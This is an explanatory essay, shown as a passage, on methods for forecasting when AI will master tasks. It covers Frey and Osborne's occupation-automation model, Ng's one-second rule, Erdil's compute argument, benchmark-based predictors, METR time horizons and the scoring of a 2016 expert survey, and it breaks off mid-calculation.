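After judging a task on training data, checkable answers, physical contact and tolerance of error, a forecaster still has to combine those judgements. Some researchers use a statistical model for this step, which estimates from examples how much each feature matters. The best-known attempt is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They judged 47% of American employment to be at high risk.

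### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Frey and Osborne, together with other machine learning researchers, read the job descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included taxi drivers, cashiers and dishwashers, while surgeons, clergy and waiters were among those that got a 0.

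They then described every occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs require. The ratings stood for three "bottlenecks" they expected to hold automation back.

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

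To extend the 70 labels to all 702 occupations, they used a *Gaussian process classifier*. It works rather like a vote in which each labelled occupation has more influence over occupations that resemble it. A formula called a *kernel* measures the resemblance. The one they chose has the standard form

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two occupations' ratings, σ² sets the overall scale, and ℓ sets how quickly influence fades. With σ = 1, two occupations with identical ratings have a similarity of 1. At a distance of ℓ the similarity is 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is only 0.01.

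Suppose σ and ℓ are both 1, and we want to score a job at distance 1 from an occupation labelled automatable and distance 2 from one labelled not automatable. The two labelled occupations are 3 apart. If we count the first label as +1 and the second as −1, the job's score is

f ≈ 1.01 × (0.607 − 0.135) ≈ 0.48.

The factor of 1.01 corrects for the slight resemblance between the two neighbours. The same correction stops a cluster of nearly identical occupations from counting as many separate votes. A logistic curve then turns the score into a probability:

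1 / (1 + e^(−0.48)) ≈ 0.62.

The real classifier works on the same principle, but it estimates the neighbours' values of f from their labels instead of fixing them at +1 and −1, and it allows for uncertainty.

A job far from every labelled occupation gets a score near 0 and so a probability near 0.5. A probability of 0.5 can therefore mean that a job's neighbours disagree or that it has no close neighbours. Neighbours can also outweigh a labelled occupation's own label. Waiters were labelled 0, but the model gave them a probability of 0.94. Frey and Osborne intended this because they wanted the model to correct labels that were probably mistakes.

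To test the classifier, they trained it on half the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random automatable occupation above a random non-automatable one. Their model scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model and 0.5 for guessing. But the test compared the predictions with their own labels, so it shows only that their opinions followed a pattern in the ratings. The model would have scored just as well if the labels had been consistently wrong.

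The choice of nine ratings was also a judgement. In *The Future of Work*, a student project supervised by Osborne, Perkio searched for the ratings that best reproduced a set of labels. The best combination contained only two ratings, originality and service orientation, and service orientation was not among the original nine.

### How the scores have aged

The table compares some of the scores with AI and robot abilities in late 2026. A dash means the occupation had no hand label.

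| Occupation | Label | Score | Closest ability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.004 | Software can report clearly normal mammograms alone |
| Software developers (applications) | – | 0.04 | Coding agents write working programs |
| Mathematicians | – | 0.05 | Claude, with an expert's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 | Robots succeeded in 56% of trials on three chores |
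| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | – | 0.71 | Robots fold laundry for some businesses |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 0.89 | Waymo gives over half a million driverless rides a week |

The taxi score looks good, though Waymo still serves only certain areas. The scores for mathematicians and software developers look much worse, especially next to 0.90 for roofers and 0.95 for manicurists. Each score covers a whole occupation, and mathematicians also teach and explain, so it is too early to call their 0.05 wrong. But the ranking is hard to defend, because AI now does far more of a mathematician's work than of a roofer's.

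Frey and Osborne's written argument predicted AI's progress in software better than their model did. They expected that large databases of code would eventually let algorithms learn to write programs, and that these algorithms would probably improve on human programmers. None of the nine ratings covers databases of code, so the classifier could use only the fact that software developers need originality.

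Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks have held up unevenly. They thought that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as jokes written by people. It also cites a study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Tests like these are much easier than negotiating a contract or comforting a patient, but the results suggest that creative and social work was a weaker barrier than Frey and Osborne assumed in 2013. Their prediction that perception and manipulation would remain difficult for a decade or two has held up much better.

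In 2023, Frey said in the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* that he still expected the bottlenecks to limit automation for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs.

The model made little use of manual dexterity, the bottleneck to automation that has held up best. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) found that occupations requiring more dexterity got higher automation scores, although dexterity was supposed to protect them. Jobs that need more dexterity tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the labels assigned by hand closely followed the ratings for those two skills but had almost no relation to the dexterity ratings. This is probably why roofers and manicurists scored so high.

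The kernel makes this kind of error more likely. It adds up the differences between two occupations across all nine ratings, so two occupations can count as similar despite a large difference in dexterity if the other eight differences are small. But if dexterity is a bottleneck, a high dexterity rating alone should be enough to prevent automation. A Gaussian process can learn such a rule from enough examples, but 70 labels are very few for nine ratings.

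Coelli and Borland also criticised the labels. The researchers had labelled accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff and advise organisations on their finances. They had also assumed that enough data existed, although gathering it is part of the work. Twelve of the thirteen non-routine office and professional occupations labelled automatable had average or above-average ratings for gathering information. The history of music transcription suggests that whether the data exists can be the main thing a forecaster needs to find out.

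### Tests against employment

Several economists have checked the scores against later changes in employment. This is an indirect test, because Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what technology could do over "perhaps a decade or two", not how many jobs would disappear. The number of working radiologists is similarly weak evidence of whether AI can read scans. But if the scores measured something real, employment should at least have grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations than in others.

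Coelli and Borland compared employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew about 6.6 percentage points less in an occupation with a score of 1 than in one with a score of 0, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation between occupations. Economists already used a much simpler method, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Those categories explained 8.2% of the variation, and adding the scores raised this only to 8.4%.

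ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) also found a weak relationship over a longer period, with a correlation of 0.26 between the scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021. Insurance underwriters had one of the highest scores, and their number grew by 16.4%. Recreational therapists had the lowest score, and their number fell by 8.9%.

Broady and colleagues looked at 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, taken from lists of the jobs that Microsoft's Copilot assistant seemed to help with most and least. This is a different set from the 70 occupations with hand labels.

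| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% |

The gap between the low group and the others fits the forecast. The high group's apparent advantage over the moderate group depends on a single occupation. Employment of people who work as models, an occupation that scored 0.98, rose by 131%, and without them the high group's average would also be about −6%. Employment of telemarketers, who had the highest score of all 702 occupations, fell by 51%. The period also includes the pandemic, and some of the large declines had little to do with computers. For example, the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, while the number of roofers rose by 5%.

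In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, the economist Robin Hanson describes research with Keller Scholl that measured automation itself, instead of employment, in 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019. Experts' judgements about which jobs were vulnerable to *future* automation predicted which jobs already had more of it. But the judgements no longer helped once the researchers included 25 ordinary O\*NET ratings, which together explained over half the variation in automation. The strongest predictor among these ratings was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. When asked about the future, the experts had apparently described jobs similar to the ones machines already did.

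### Ng's one-second rule

A forecaster can also rely on one feature. In the Harvard Business Review article *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Ng's examples included spotting suspicious behaviour in security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

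The rule described the best method of its day fairly well. Most successful systems in 2016 learned to turn an input A into an output B, such as a photograph into a label or a recording into a transcript. Ng explained that this takes many matched examples, and that speech recognition requires tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. People can usually make and record a quick judgement thousands of times, which produces matched examples.

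The rule has predicted reasonably well which perception tasks AI would soon master. The pedestrian example shows its limits, because a system can make that judgement correctly on nearly every image and still be years from driving safely. The rule also sets no fixed date, so a critic can't easily show that a capability AI still lacks is overdue.

The rule did not imply that slower tasks were safe from AI, and anyone who read it that way was badly wrong. Nine years after the article was published, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem. The time a task takes people is still a useful measure of its difficulty, as later work on time horizons suggests, but the limit of what AI can do did not stay near one second.

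### Erdil's case against judging by resemblance

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters repeatedly make the mistake of assuming that future AI will do things similar to what AI does at the time, only better and more cheaply. Then a new method arrives and AI becomes good at something they had not predicted.

Erdil's first example is Frey and Osborne's statement that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. The second is the idea, popular in the late 2010s, that AI is essentially a technology for making predictions. The third is a table from Ng's 2016 article, which left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, all prominent abilities of AI by 2025.

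The first example is unfair. A few pages after that statement, Frey and Osborne wrote that computerisation was no longer confined to tasks that programmers could write as rules, and was spreading wherever large amounts of data became available. They were wrong about which tasks were exempt from this. The other two examples fit Erdil's description better, but the essay was written to show a pattern of failure and does not count the cases where resemblance worked, so it can't show how often the method fails.

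Erdil's most detailed target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts from the 20% of tasks that language models seemed able to affect, and assumes that automation would pay for 23% of those. On these tasks AI would save 30% of labour costs, and labour makes up half of all costs, so total costs would fall by 15%. The gain is then roughly

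0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%.

Erdil considers Acemoglu's estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of the language models of 2024, but objects to its first number, the share of tasks AI can affect, because that share will grow over ten years. The objection is strong, although Acemoglu's ten years have not passed, so the estimate does not yet count as a failure. The same arithmetic with 60% of tasks would give 2.4%, and the method does not specify how fast the share should rise.

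Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but says that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all.

### Testing Erdil's alternative

For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. The essay lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network that performs any mental task a person can:

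- about 10¹⁵ calculations per second while running, roughly what the brain is thought to perform,
- about 10²⁴ calculations for training, because a person reaches 30 after about a billion seconds,
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, which is a limit set by the size of the human genome, and
- as much training data as a person experiences.

By 2025, in Erdil's view, developers had enough computing power for the first two and enough data for most tasks. The missing part was the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, a limit that comes from physics. Developers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025, and Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of reaching it by then is

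3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

Starting from 10²⁶ instead gives 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

By the standard Erdil applies to others, the first problem with this calculation is that its answer depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. The limit of 10⁴⁵ is a ceiling on what evolution could have used, and the real requirement may be far lower. With a ceiling of 10³⁶, the same calculation gives 3/6, or 50%. The essay's leading example of the method is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which no one can score yet either.

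The essay also predicts the order in which AI will match people at different tasks, which is easier to test. The first should be tasks where AI has more data and where evolution has not given people an especially good algorithm. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to come early, and seeing and moving to come late, in line with Moravec's paradox. A well-known study of language models had instead treated a task's need for scientific skill as a reason to expect the models to struggle with it.

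Erdil's prediction about mathematics has since come true. AI won Olympiad gold four months after the essay appeared and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while robots were still failing almost half the time at tidying unfamiliar homes. But the essay also included a chart of how quickly the new reasoning models were improving at mathematics. Simply extending that chart would have led to the same prediction, so we can't judge from this result which method is better.

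The methods differ more clearly in robotics. Generalist AI's robot dataset contains about 31 years of recordings, or roughly a billion seconds. By Erdil's count, robots now have about as much data as a 30-year-old person, and frontier models have enough computing power. Yet robots still have trouble with new tasks. Erdil could reply that the algorithm is still missing, or that the recordings don't include touch. Either may be true, but his framework provides no way to identify which tasks most need the missing algorithm, or to tell from outside when someone has found it. Frey and Osborne at least gave each occupation a number that others could check.

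A task that meets all four conditions should be possible, but one that fails some of them may be possible too. AlphaGo made up for a worse learning algorithm with more data, playing millions more games against itself than any person could play. The conditions are therefore better for identifying tasks that are feasible than tasks that will take a long time.

### Predicting scores from other scores

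The models described so far had few real outcomes to learn from. Once language models had attempted thousands of benchmark questions, researchers could fit predictors to those results.

An early study used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network's predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in scores withheld at random.

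That is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. When one score is missing at random, the training data usually contains scores for the same task from slightly larger and smaller models, and the predictor can estimate the missing score from those. It learns about each task only from results on that task, so it would have no basis for predicting scores on a task that no model has attempted, which is the case a forecaster usually cares about.

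Predictions like this work because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences between them. In the simplest version, each model m has one ability θₘ, and its success rate on task t is

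1 / (1 + exp(−(wₜθₘ − bₜ))),

where bₜ is the difficulty of the task and wₜ is how strongly it depends on the ability. Suppose that a model with θ = 0 succeeds 27% of the time on some task and a model with θ = 1 succeeds 50% of the time. Then w and b are both about 1. If a third model has θ = 3 according to its scores on *other* benchmarks, we can predict that it will succeed about 88% of the time on this one.

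Ruan and colleagues used a quantitative form of task analogy to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents from their scores on simpler tests that did not involve acting as an agent, and the predictions were accurate. The source and target tasks looked quite different, and they derived the relationship between the tasks from data instead of from anyone's impression of similarity.

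However, a larger model trained on more data tends to improve at almost everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated, even if the tasks have little in common. The correlation also doesn't measure how close models are to solving the second task. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on one benchmark and 1%, 2% and 3% on another. The correlation is perfect, but if the straight line continues, a model with a full score on the first would get only 5% on the second.

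The relationship can also break down when developers train a model for one of the tasks. That may be why GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robots far better than expected from its programming scores.

### Rating what each question demands

Predicting how AI will perform on a task that no model has tried requires a description of the task that doesn't come from models' results. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated benchmark questions by the knowledge and thinking they demand. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the resulting collection, called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question is rated on 18 scales, from 0 for a negligible demand to 5 or more for an extreme one.

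The ratings don't depend on how well models perform, so a question that demands level 4 reasoning keeps that rating as models improve, whereas a score of 90% on a benchmark means less as more models reach it. The ratings can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests, for instance if a supposed test of reasoning mostly demands specialist knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings, together with one for how hard an answer is to guess, to train an *assessor*, a separate program that predicts whether a given AI model will answer a given question correctly. They report high predictive power for new questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen in training. The result on unseen tasks and benchmarks matters more for forecasting, because the assessor could not rely on earlier results from the same test.

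This is broadly Frey and Osborne's method with better data. Both projects describe a task by a list of human-readable demands and learn from examples which combinations a machine can handle. But Frey and Osborne had 70 labels, which recorded their own opinions, while the assessor learns from thousands of questions that an AI model got right or wrong.

"Unfamiliar" has a narrow meaning here, because every question in the collection is text and comes from a benchmark that someone could score. A new benchmark of science questions is much less unfamiliar than folding a shirt or running a wedding. The assessor's success is good evidence that the demand scales carry over between written tests, but almost no evidence about other kinds of tasks.

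A demand rating also assumes that any competent solver must have a particular ability. As with other shared-difficulty arguments, a system may solve the task without that ability. On puzzles that seem to demand visual reasoning, for example, coding agents beat the video generators by writing programs that drew the answers. A rating based on how people solve the puzzles would probably have led forecasters to expect the wrong systems to do better.

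### Why predicting a score differs from predicting an arrival

All the predictors fitted to benchmark results estimate how an existing model will perform. That model's abilities are fixed, and researchers can measure them by giving it other questions. A forecast of when AI will master a task concerns a model that nobody has built yet. The forecaster has to estimate that model's abilities as well as the task's difficulty, and the predictors help only with the difficulty.

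Difficulty is also hardest to estimate for the tasks people most want forecasts about. Suppose the best current model fails all 100 attempts at a task. Its true success rate is then probably below 3%, but the failures are consistent with both 1% and one in a billion. In the formula above, 1% corresponds to wθ − b ≈ −4.6 and one in a billion to about −20.7. If wθ rose by 1 every year, the model's successors would reach a 50% success rate in about five years in the first case and twenty-one in the second.

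A predictor fitted to past results also assumes that the relationship between tasks will stay the same, but new methods change it. A model fitted in 2019 to the results of game-playing programs and robots would have given no indication that language models would later control robot arms. Developers also target benchmarks that have become well known, collecting data for them and training on similar problems, so scores can rise faster than one would expect from the underlying abilities.

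These predictors are much more useful for judging whether an existing model can do a task nobody has tried it on, a question that comes up just before AI masters the task. For the music market on Manifold, the question would have been which systems available in 2024 could transcribe the song. Demand ratings for audio might have helped to answer this without testing every system, but they would not have helped anyone in 2023 predict how much labelled music would exist by 2026.

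## Turning a resemblance into a date

To predict when AI will master a target task, a forecaster needs to know how well AI does the task now, how well it has to do it, and how fast it is improving. A task analogy gives little information about the first two. The forecaster can use it to estimate the third by assuming that AI's performance on the target task will follow the same path as its performance on the source task, some years later.

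If performance on some scale doubles every d months, the wait is

months = d × log₂(needed level / present level).

The scale has to mean the same thing for both tasks. Benchmark percentages aren't comparable in this way, since 20% on a hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take people.

### The time horizon

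A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 170 software and research tasks, ranging from picking out the right file in a few seconds to projects that take many hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the length t of each of these was the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took.

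For a model with horizon h, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, this is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete about 80% of 20-minute tasks. This agrees with the researchers' finding that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

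A model's 50% time horizon is a better guide to a whole class of tasks than to any one task, because the model doesn't have an even chance at every task near that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

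From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon on these tasks doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months from 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models tested, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to nine existing benchmarks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, so for those METR assumed β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one. For example, if every task took people two minutes and a model scored 80%, its horizon would be about ten minutes.

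| Kind of task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating desktop programs and websites | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

Progress was not clearly slowing in any of these areas.

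The driving figure comes from reports of how far Teslas travel before the driver has to take over. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to a half at t = k ln 2, so METR multiplied the average time by ln 2.

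The 20-month doubling time is for Tesla's software alone and may not be typical of driverless cars. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo had not published the data needed to calculate its trend.

### From a gap to a date

Suppose AI's time horizon is 50 times shorter on a target task than on its source task, roughly the gap METR found for computer use. The target horizon must then double log₂ 50, or about 5.6, times to reach the source task's present level.

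| Doubling time on the target task | Wait |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 20 months | 9.4 years |

The first row matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. But the resemblance between the tasks and the size of the gap are the same in every row, so the forecast depends mostly on whether the target task improves at the same rate as the source task.

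Mistakes about the gap matter much less. If the gap were 100 instead of 50, AI would need only one more doubling, which takes four months at the fast rate. Across METR's whole range of 40 to 100, the wait at that rate ranges from 21 to 27 months.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds about 2.3 doublings, which take nine months at the fast rate and nearly four years at the slow one.

The source task's rate can change too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would grow from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, a forecaster who borrows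 the source task's rate must choose between the long-run rate and the recent one, and for a 50-fold gap that choice changes the date by more than a year.

### Computer use since 2025

Developers have released many models since METR's comparison, so we can check whether computer use kept up. The main benchmark at the time, OSWorld, consists of desktop computer tasks that take people about two minutes. In May 2025 the best system scored 42.5%. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) expected scores to exceed 85% by the end of that year.

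This took longer than Ho expected. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, above the human score of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% to 1 August 2026.

METR's model would have given a better date. Going from 42.5% to 85% multiplies the odds of success by

(0.85 / 0.15) / (0.425 / 0.575) ≈ 7.7,

which takes ln 7.7 / 0.6, or about 3.4, doublings of the horizon. At four months each, scores would have passed 85% in about June 2026. Ho's date required a doubling every ten weeks or so. The comparison is not exact, because XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems with it in July 2025.

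Longer tasks provide a second check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using scattered receipts and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the short tasks, but it completed only 20.6% of the long ones.

These scores are less contradictory than they look. If we assume every task has the median length and set β to 0.6, we get a horizon of about 13 minutes from the short tasks and about 20 minutes from the long ones.

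According to METR's figures, the computer-use horizon was roughly two minutes in March 2025. The next table shows the horizons that different doubling times would have implied for June 2026, 15 months later.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 27 minutes |
| 7 months | 9 minutes |
| 20 months | 3 minutes |

The 20-minute estimate is closest to the first row. Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the long tasks, which implies a horizon of about 65 minutes. Steel.dev warns that this run used modified tasks and grading, so some of the gain may not be real. With a two-year lag, computer use would reach a 100-minute horizon in about spring 2027. So far, progress appears to be on schedule or slightly early.

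AI improved at computer use about as fast as it did at software tasks, but its computer use does not seem to have caught up. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 managed an estimated 12 hours on software tasks, 36 times the 20 minutes that the newer Opus 4.8 managed on computer use. Thomas Kwa of METR had predicted something similar in a comment on Ho's article, saying that benchmarks closer to economic value would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates".

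This is encouraging for forecasts that borrow a rate, but the horizon estimates are rough. Opus 4.8's horizon would be about 4 minutes if β were 0.3 for the long tasks, and about 38 minutes if β were 1. The benchmark's developers also found that tasks that are easy for people often remain hard for agents, and concluded that trends in time horizons transfer only partially.

It is also easy to choose the wrong score. OSWorld 2.0 has a partial score, which gives credit for each step completed, and a stricter score, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8, which came earlier, is its partial score of 54.8%, not its strict score of 20.6%.

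The lag lasted even though its apparent cause changed. METR had suggested that poor tools might explain it, since more than 75% of a sample of failures on the original OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks. If so, computer use might have caught up quickly once models could click accurately. By June 2026, basic screen control was no longer the main problem, but agents forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

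### How far to trust the human times

Many of METR's task lengths were estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, Kwa attempted 28 questions and used his own times. For programming contests, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such choices.

The forecast also depends on whose time the researchers use. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Using the maintainers' times would shorten the horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that moves a forecast by 9 to 17 months without any change in what AI can do.

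For some tasks, length has little to do with difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That doesn't mean it could do 16 hours of human work, because a question about a long video may require no more steps than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the recording to find the answer.

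METR tested another explanation, that long videos contain more irrelevant material. It ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts also had little or no effect on the model's score. Price was no better a measure of difficulty on a set of freelance programming jobs. The model o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive jobs.

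Measuring the source task has become harder as well. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January contained only 31 that take people eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that much of the progress in 2025 was in horizons of one to four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks.

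### Benchmarks and real work

METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work of the same kind because they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Ho uses email to show what benchmarks leave out. A language model can write a convincing email in seconds, but replying to a colleague may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded or on what the sender privately wants. A person needs only a few minutes to reply because they already know these things.

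Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is growing. If so, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of doublings. Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

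A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. A slower doubling rate would delay it by much more. Naam's evidence on the rate covers only a few months, and the benchmark horizons were converted from a general index of model scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence still seriously challenges Kwa's prediction, because it concerns the work that forecasters usually care about, whereas the computer-use results compare one benchmark with another.

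The open-ended tasks in METR's November update also suggest a gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A single round of results does not show how fast models are improving at such tasks, so it cannot be used to predict when they will master them.

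METR had few examples of tasks on which AI was far behind. It noted that researchers may choose benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make fast rates look more typical than they are. AI was far behind on computer use but still improved at the faster rate, while Tesla's driving software, which makes rare but dangerous errors, improved more slowly. With so few examples, there is little basis for saying which is more common.

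### Effort and demand

How fast AI improves at a task also depends on how much effort people put into it. Computer use has had a lot of commercial attention because an agent that can operate ordinary software could do many kinds of office work. OpenAI listed it first among GPT-6 Astra's strengths. With less investment, computer use might have improved much more slowly, even though the tasks would have been the same.

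Music transcription attracted far less investment, and a forecaster who gave it speech recognition's rate would have been assuming a similar effort. One way to allow for this is to add a starting delay of s months:

months = s + d × log₂(needed level / present level).

If a task is 50 times behind and would improve at the four-month rate once a well-funded laboratory took it up, the wait is 23 months when work starts today. It is nearly five years if nobody starts for three years. The delay before work starts depends on what companies expect to earn and what else they could work on, so comparing the tasks will not reveal it.

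A past rate of progress can also become outdated when AI companies put new effort into a task. Playground suspects that they have begun training their language models to control robots. If so, the slower trend on its robot index before September 2026 mostly reflects progress made without that effort.

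## How often such forecasts have come true

Apparently nobody has collected forecasts based on task analogies and counted how many came true. The nearest study, Green and Armstrong's experiment, concerned conflicts between people and involved no dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, concludes that most earlier AI forecasts of any kind had not been very effective. One exception used a trend rather than a task analogy. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig charted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake human experts.

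This leaves two indirect kinds of evidence: surveys in which experts dated many tasks at once, and individual analogies whose results are known.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

The largest set of old forecasts about specific tasks comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Machine learning researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry and assembling LEGO, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

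Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the median answers in early 2023. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore compared the experts' forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI had publicly done a year after that. The forecasts implied that AI would have achieved about 9 of the 32 tasks, and Levermore counted 10.

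The experts could have got this total right without knowing which tasks would come first. Levermore therefore calculated a Brier score as well, after rounding nearly every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Levermore's list of tasks gives these totals:

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

A 10% forecast costs 0.9² = 0.81 if AI achieves the task and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast costs 0.25 either way. The experts' score was therefore

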